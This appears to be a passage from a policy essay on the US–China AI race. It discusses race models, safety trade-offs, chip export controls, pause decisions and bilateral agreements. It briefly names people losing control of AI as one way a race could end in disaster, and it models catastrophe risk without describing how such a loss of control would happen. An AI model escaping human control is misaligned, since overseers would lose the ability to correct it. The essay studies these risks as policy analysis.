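Arbel and Tokson call the AI race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. They connect it to the security dilemma in international relations, in which one state arms for defence, its rival takes this as a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe. Mateusz makes the same complaint about the USCC's call for a Manhattan Project-like programme. The Commission cited no evidence that Beijing was seeking a decisive advantage through AGI, and the programme might give Beijing a reason to start.

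Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a country that races can change what its rival stands to gain or lose, or at least what the rival thinks it does. Racing may also wrongly persuade the rival that restraint on both sides is impossible. Advocates of racing usually reply that China will race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if that were certain, but they doubt that anyone can be certain. They also point out that a country that isn't racing has more ways to persuade its rival to stop.

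China's conduct so far gives some support to both sides. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing required Chinese companies to get import licences case by case. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. If Beijing expected superintelligence to decide everything by 2028, it would probably have bought all the chips it could. It may instead expect a long contest and be limiting imports to build up its own chipmakers.

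The same facts are some evidence against the theory that American racing provokes Chinese racing. Two years after the USCC's report, and after much American talk of winning, China still hasn't pooled its chips in a single national project. But a Chinese response may take longer. After the missile gap, the Soviet build-up followed the American one by several years.

Self-fulfilling forecasts are hard to score. If an American forecast of a Chinese crash programme leads Washington to start its own, and Beijing follows, the forecast will look accurate even though it helped cause the programme it predicted. Observers can distinguish this from a forecast that was right from the start only if they know what Beijing was doing before Washington moved, so the import licences of 2026 are worth recording now.

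### When knowing more raises the danger

Better measurements of the AI gap might seem to help everyone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found a reason for doubt in a simple model of a race:

1. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions).
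3. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A large µ therefore means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

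Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, so all n teams choose the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1-in-n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes its own AI more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε ÷ n. The gain equals the loss at s = µ ÷ (e × n). If that comes to more than 1, the teams choose full safety.

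If each team knows only its own ability, weaker teams take more risks. With two teams and e = 1, a team of ability x chooses a safety level of x ÷ 2, up to a maximum of 1.

If every team knows every other team's ability, only the top two matter. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s, the runner-up must set its own level slightly below s − Δ to win, so winning is worth roughly s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ ÷ e, so the leader chooses that level, at which the runner-up has no reason to cut safety further. For example, a leader who is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) builds an AI with a 30 percent chance of working.

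These formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum ability (µ) | Nobody knows any ability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest, but it is no longer possible, because labs know roughly how good their own models are, and Epoch AI and CAISI publish scores for everyone else's. The realistic choice is between the last two columns, where the difference is smaller and sometimes reverses. Openness is safer than secrecy when enmity is low and cutting corners brings a large advantage.

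The model also has no way for teams to agree to stop. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust, and information is more useful in later models. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they can't see clearly whether a rival has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give up.

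In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Haotian Ding (2026) considers a lab that has proof of a dangerous capability and can warn the public. The warning helps people defend themselves, but a rival may take it as a sign of progress and speed up. If the lab benefits from warning only by lowering the risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its warnings reduce the overall risk, because it would stay silent if they didn't. Paying labs to report can undo this result.

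In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified AI race made less safe choices when they fell behind. Exaggerated reports of a rival's lead could therefore encourage less safe choices in Washington or Beijing.

### Short timelines

An advocate who expects powerful AI by 2029 can drop every premise about births, GDP and crossover dates. The argument then rests only on forecasts for the next two to five years, and forecasts are generally more accurate over short periods. This is the best reply to critics who cite the failures of long-range forecasting.

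A policy that relies on short forecasts works only for subjects on which those forecasts are accurate. American agencies were badly wrong even about how many long-range missiles the Soviets already had in 1961. No one has a track record of forecasting, over any horizon, how much military advantage a lead in AI gives.

The argument also depends on AI arriving when its advocates expect. In the 2023 survey, experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect this within a decade, and past forecasts underestimated the speed of AI progress, which favours advocates who expected it early. But if the date slipped well into the 2030s, China might have its own advanced chips, and advocates would again need long-range forecasts. Aschenbrenner expects AGI in about 2027, so his forecast can be checked within thirteen months.

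### Insurance against a severe loss

A 24 percent chance that a rival will gain a decisive advantage, or even a 5 percent chance, can justify a large expense, just as a household insures against fire without expecting one. This reasoning holds even if compounding doubts make the race argument improbable.

Unlike buying fire insurance, racing might make other disasters more likely. Rendall and colleagues name three ways that a race can end in disaster for the United States: the rival wins, the race causes a war, or people lose control of the AI. Suppose that racing cuts the chance of a Chinese decisive advantage from 10 percent to 5 percent and raises the chance of losing control from 5 percent to 10 percent. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the money spent on racing has not made the country safer. Insurance is also a reason for caution, so anyone who uses it to justify racing has to compare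 the sizes of the risks.

Forecasters also have little track record of distinguishing between small risks, since even Tetlock's long-range study rounded the smallest ones to zero. The reply is therefore strongest for precautions that cost little or protect against several dangers at once.

### A lead that pays for safety

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want a lead partly so that America can slow down without falling behind. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* supports this reasoning. When abilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by its enmity, so a longer lead allows more precautions. Halving the enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead.

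Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, offers a way to estimate how much a lead would let a lab cut its research. He models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best human experts. In his model, three labs that each put half of their compute into research get through this period in 18 months. Cutting that share to 25 percent delays the end by only about four months, because compute keeps growing and a slower lab later catches up on some of the lost work. By Gan's formula, the six-month delay that Aschenbrenner had in mind requires a cut to about 19 percent.

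The timing of the delay also matters. Gan's calibration puts three quarters of the danger in the last three months, so a leader that saved its slack for the end could cover most of the danger. The three-quarters figure is an assumption, and the leader would have to recognise the last three months when they came.

A bigger difficulty is that no single company holds the national lead. If OpenAI is a few weeks behind Anthropic, Anthropic can't stop for six months just because China is eight months behind. Gan finds that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule for all of them, because its rivals slow down only partly. A rule for all three labs would stretch the 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. Gan took the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project as an illustration, and a lower figure would make the best pace faster.

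No such rule exists. On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. The claim that a lead will be used for safety is therefore a forecast about American conduct, and advocates haven't explained who would make the companies use the lead that way.

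### The critics' own forecasts

Critics of racing make forecasts too, and the boldest is that no lead in AI will be decisive. In his 2026 essay *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience in China, points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He says the AI gap has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, and concludes that any advantage in software is temporary. Mateusz adds that the United States failed in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite being far stronger than its opponents.

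Graylin's estimate of the gap is at the low end of the published range. Washington's crackdown on distillation may be widening the gap again, which suggests that policy can slow the leaks. The nuclear monopoly is only one case, and Washington never tried to use it to conquer anyone. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technical leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the lithography behind the best AI chips. At least part of the lead in AI therefore rests on technology that doesn't leak easily.

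Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improving AI would make a lead permanent, because most technologies show diminishing returns. Since they wrote in May, METR has found signs that AI is already speeding up AI research. This weakens their forecast but doesn't refute it, because the speed-up may fade. They also write that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the whole American grid has, but it added about a third of the American grid's capacity.

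The disagreement over decisive advantage is largely about nuclear weapons. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a leak-proof missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Neither forecast has a track record, so critics who say that no lead could ever be decisive are as overconfident as advocates who say that a lead of a few months will be enough.

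The critics' other main forecast, that safety rules would shrink the lead only slightly, is much easier to check. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post, estimates that the reporting, testing and whistleblower rules in recent state laws add about 1 percent to the cost of training a model, and that later rules on audits and chip tracking might add another 1 percent. Together, these costs would reduce America's tenfold advantage in compute, which the post equates to a lead of one to two years, to about 9.8-fold.

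On that scale, 2 percent of compute is equivalent to three to six days. If the post's estimate is too low by a factor of five and the rules take 10 percent, the loss is two and a half to five weeks. The true gap is shorter than one to two years, but a few days is also a small part of eight months. So the forecast holds up well for the rules the post discusses. It doesn't cover a pause, or a licence that a company must wait for, because the compute calculation leaves out direct delays.

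### Sorting the policies

A policy is more robust if it helps in several of the futures that forecasters can't choose between. The table covers five policies in three such futures.

| Policy | Forecast it needs most | Powerful AI by 2030, and leads are decisive | Powerful AI in the 2040s | No lead is ever decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large state programme to reach AGI first | Every step of the AI gap argument | Strongest case | Starts far too early | Expensive, and may provoke China |
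| Refusing any pause | China would keep going if America stopped | Depends on China | A short pause costs little | Little reason to refuse |
| Chip controls | Powerful AI arrives before China can replace foreign chips | Useful | Lose their force too soon | Some military value |
| Security at AI labs | None in particular | Useful | Useful | Useful against criminals |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | None in particular | Useful | Useful | Useful |

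A state programme of the kind the USCC proposed is the policy most at risk from a wrong forecast. The race argument for it assumes that AGI will arrive early, that the lead will be decisive and that the rival won't respond with a programme of its own. The programme would also be hard to cancel once thousands of people and several states depended on the money. Another argument for it requires no forecast about China. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, merging teams usually makes a race safer, so a single national project could reduce the danger by ending the contest among American companies. Anyone who supports the programme for that reason should also support limits on its speed.

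The case for refusing to pause depends mostly on a forecast of what China would do. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", which assumes that China would not pause too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models when self-interest leads states to a moratorium, assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that pausing alone would make a Chinese decisive advantage 30 percentage points more likely, and that such an advantage would be half as bad as a catastrophe. Leaving aside the benefits of winning, a pause is then worthwhile only if China is more likely than not to join it. If pausing alone adds only 10 points, the chance that China joins need only exceed one in four.

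Experts have a poor record at forecasting such choices, so it makes sense to design a policy that doesn't rely on a forecast. An offer to pause if China also pauses, with inspections, would do much less harm if the forecast is wrong than a pause by America alone. A flat refusal to pause rules out both options.

Chip controls need fewer premises than a state programme and are easier to reverse. Nobody can yet test the main forecast behind them, which is how soon China will make enough good chips of its own. Graylin predicts that denying chips will speed up China's own industry, but events in 2026 count against part of that prediction. Beijing had made replacing foreign chips a goal in 2015, seven years before the broad American controls, and when Washington loosened those controls, Beijing restricted purchases itself. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import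 licenses*, reports that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August, and that most of each company's American allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, has to stay outside the mainland.

Supporters of the controls also made a projection that didn't come true. Astral Codex Ten reported a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that selling China one of Nvidia's advanced chips would cut America's advantage in new compute from 10–30 times to about 2 times. The US government approved a different chip, and China took very few. The arithmetic may have been sound, but it depended on China buying whatever it could.

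Enforcement is easier to observe than China's future chip output. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have ended up in China. In November, Washington barred Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, 2026). Stopping smuggling makes the existing controls work better regardless of when AGI arrives.

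Chip export controls carry a risk if the peaking-power thesis is right. In 1941 an American oil embargo helped persuade Japan's leaders that time was running out. China, cut off from chips and 160 kilometres from the factories that make the best ones, could reach the same conclusion. This is a reason to prefer steady controls to sudden ones, and to keep talking to China while they are in force.

The two governments have begun to talk. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump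 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). That week, Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

These agreements barely depend on the forecasts. A channel for reporting accidents is useful whether China's economy grows by 5 percent or 2, and whether the AI gap is four months or nine. The channel also costs little, so it passes the insurance test even if it is unlikely to be used. But it may achieve little. The Shenzhen understanding doesn't slow anyone down, and neither government can check the other's compliance from a distance.

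An agreement on the speed of AI development would do more but be harder to reach. Each side would have to know what the other was training, and labs can keep their strongest models private. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which rivals see a company's internal capabilities only after a delay. Chips that report their location would help with this problem. Astral Codex Ten notes that they would also make smuggling easier to stop, so supporters of chip controls and supporters of a treaty both have a reason to fund the technology now.
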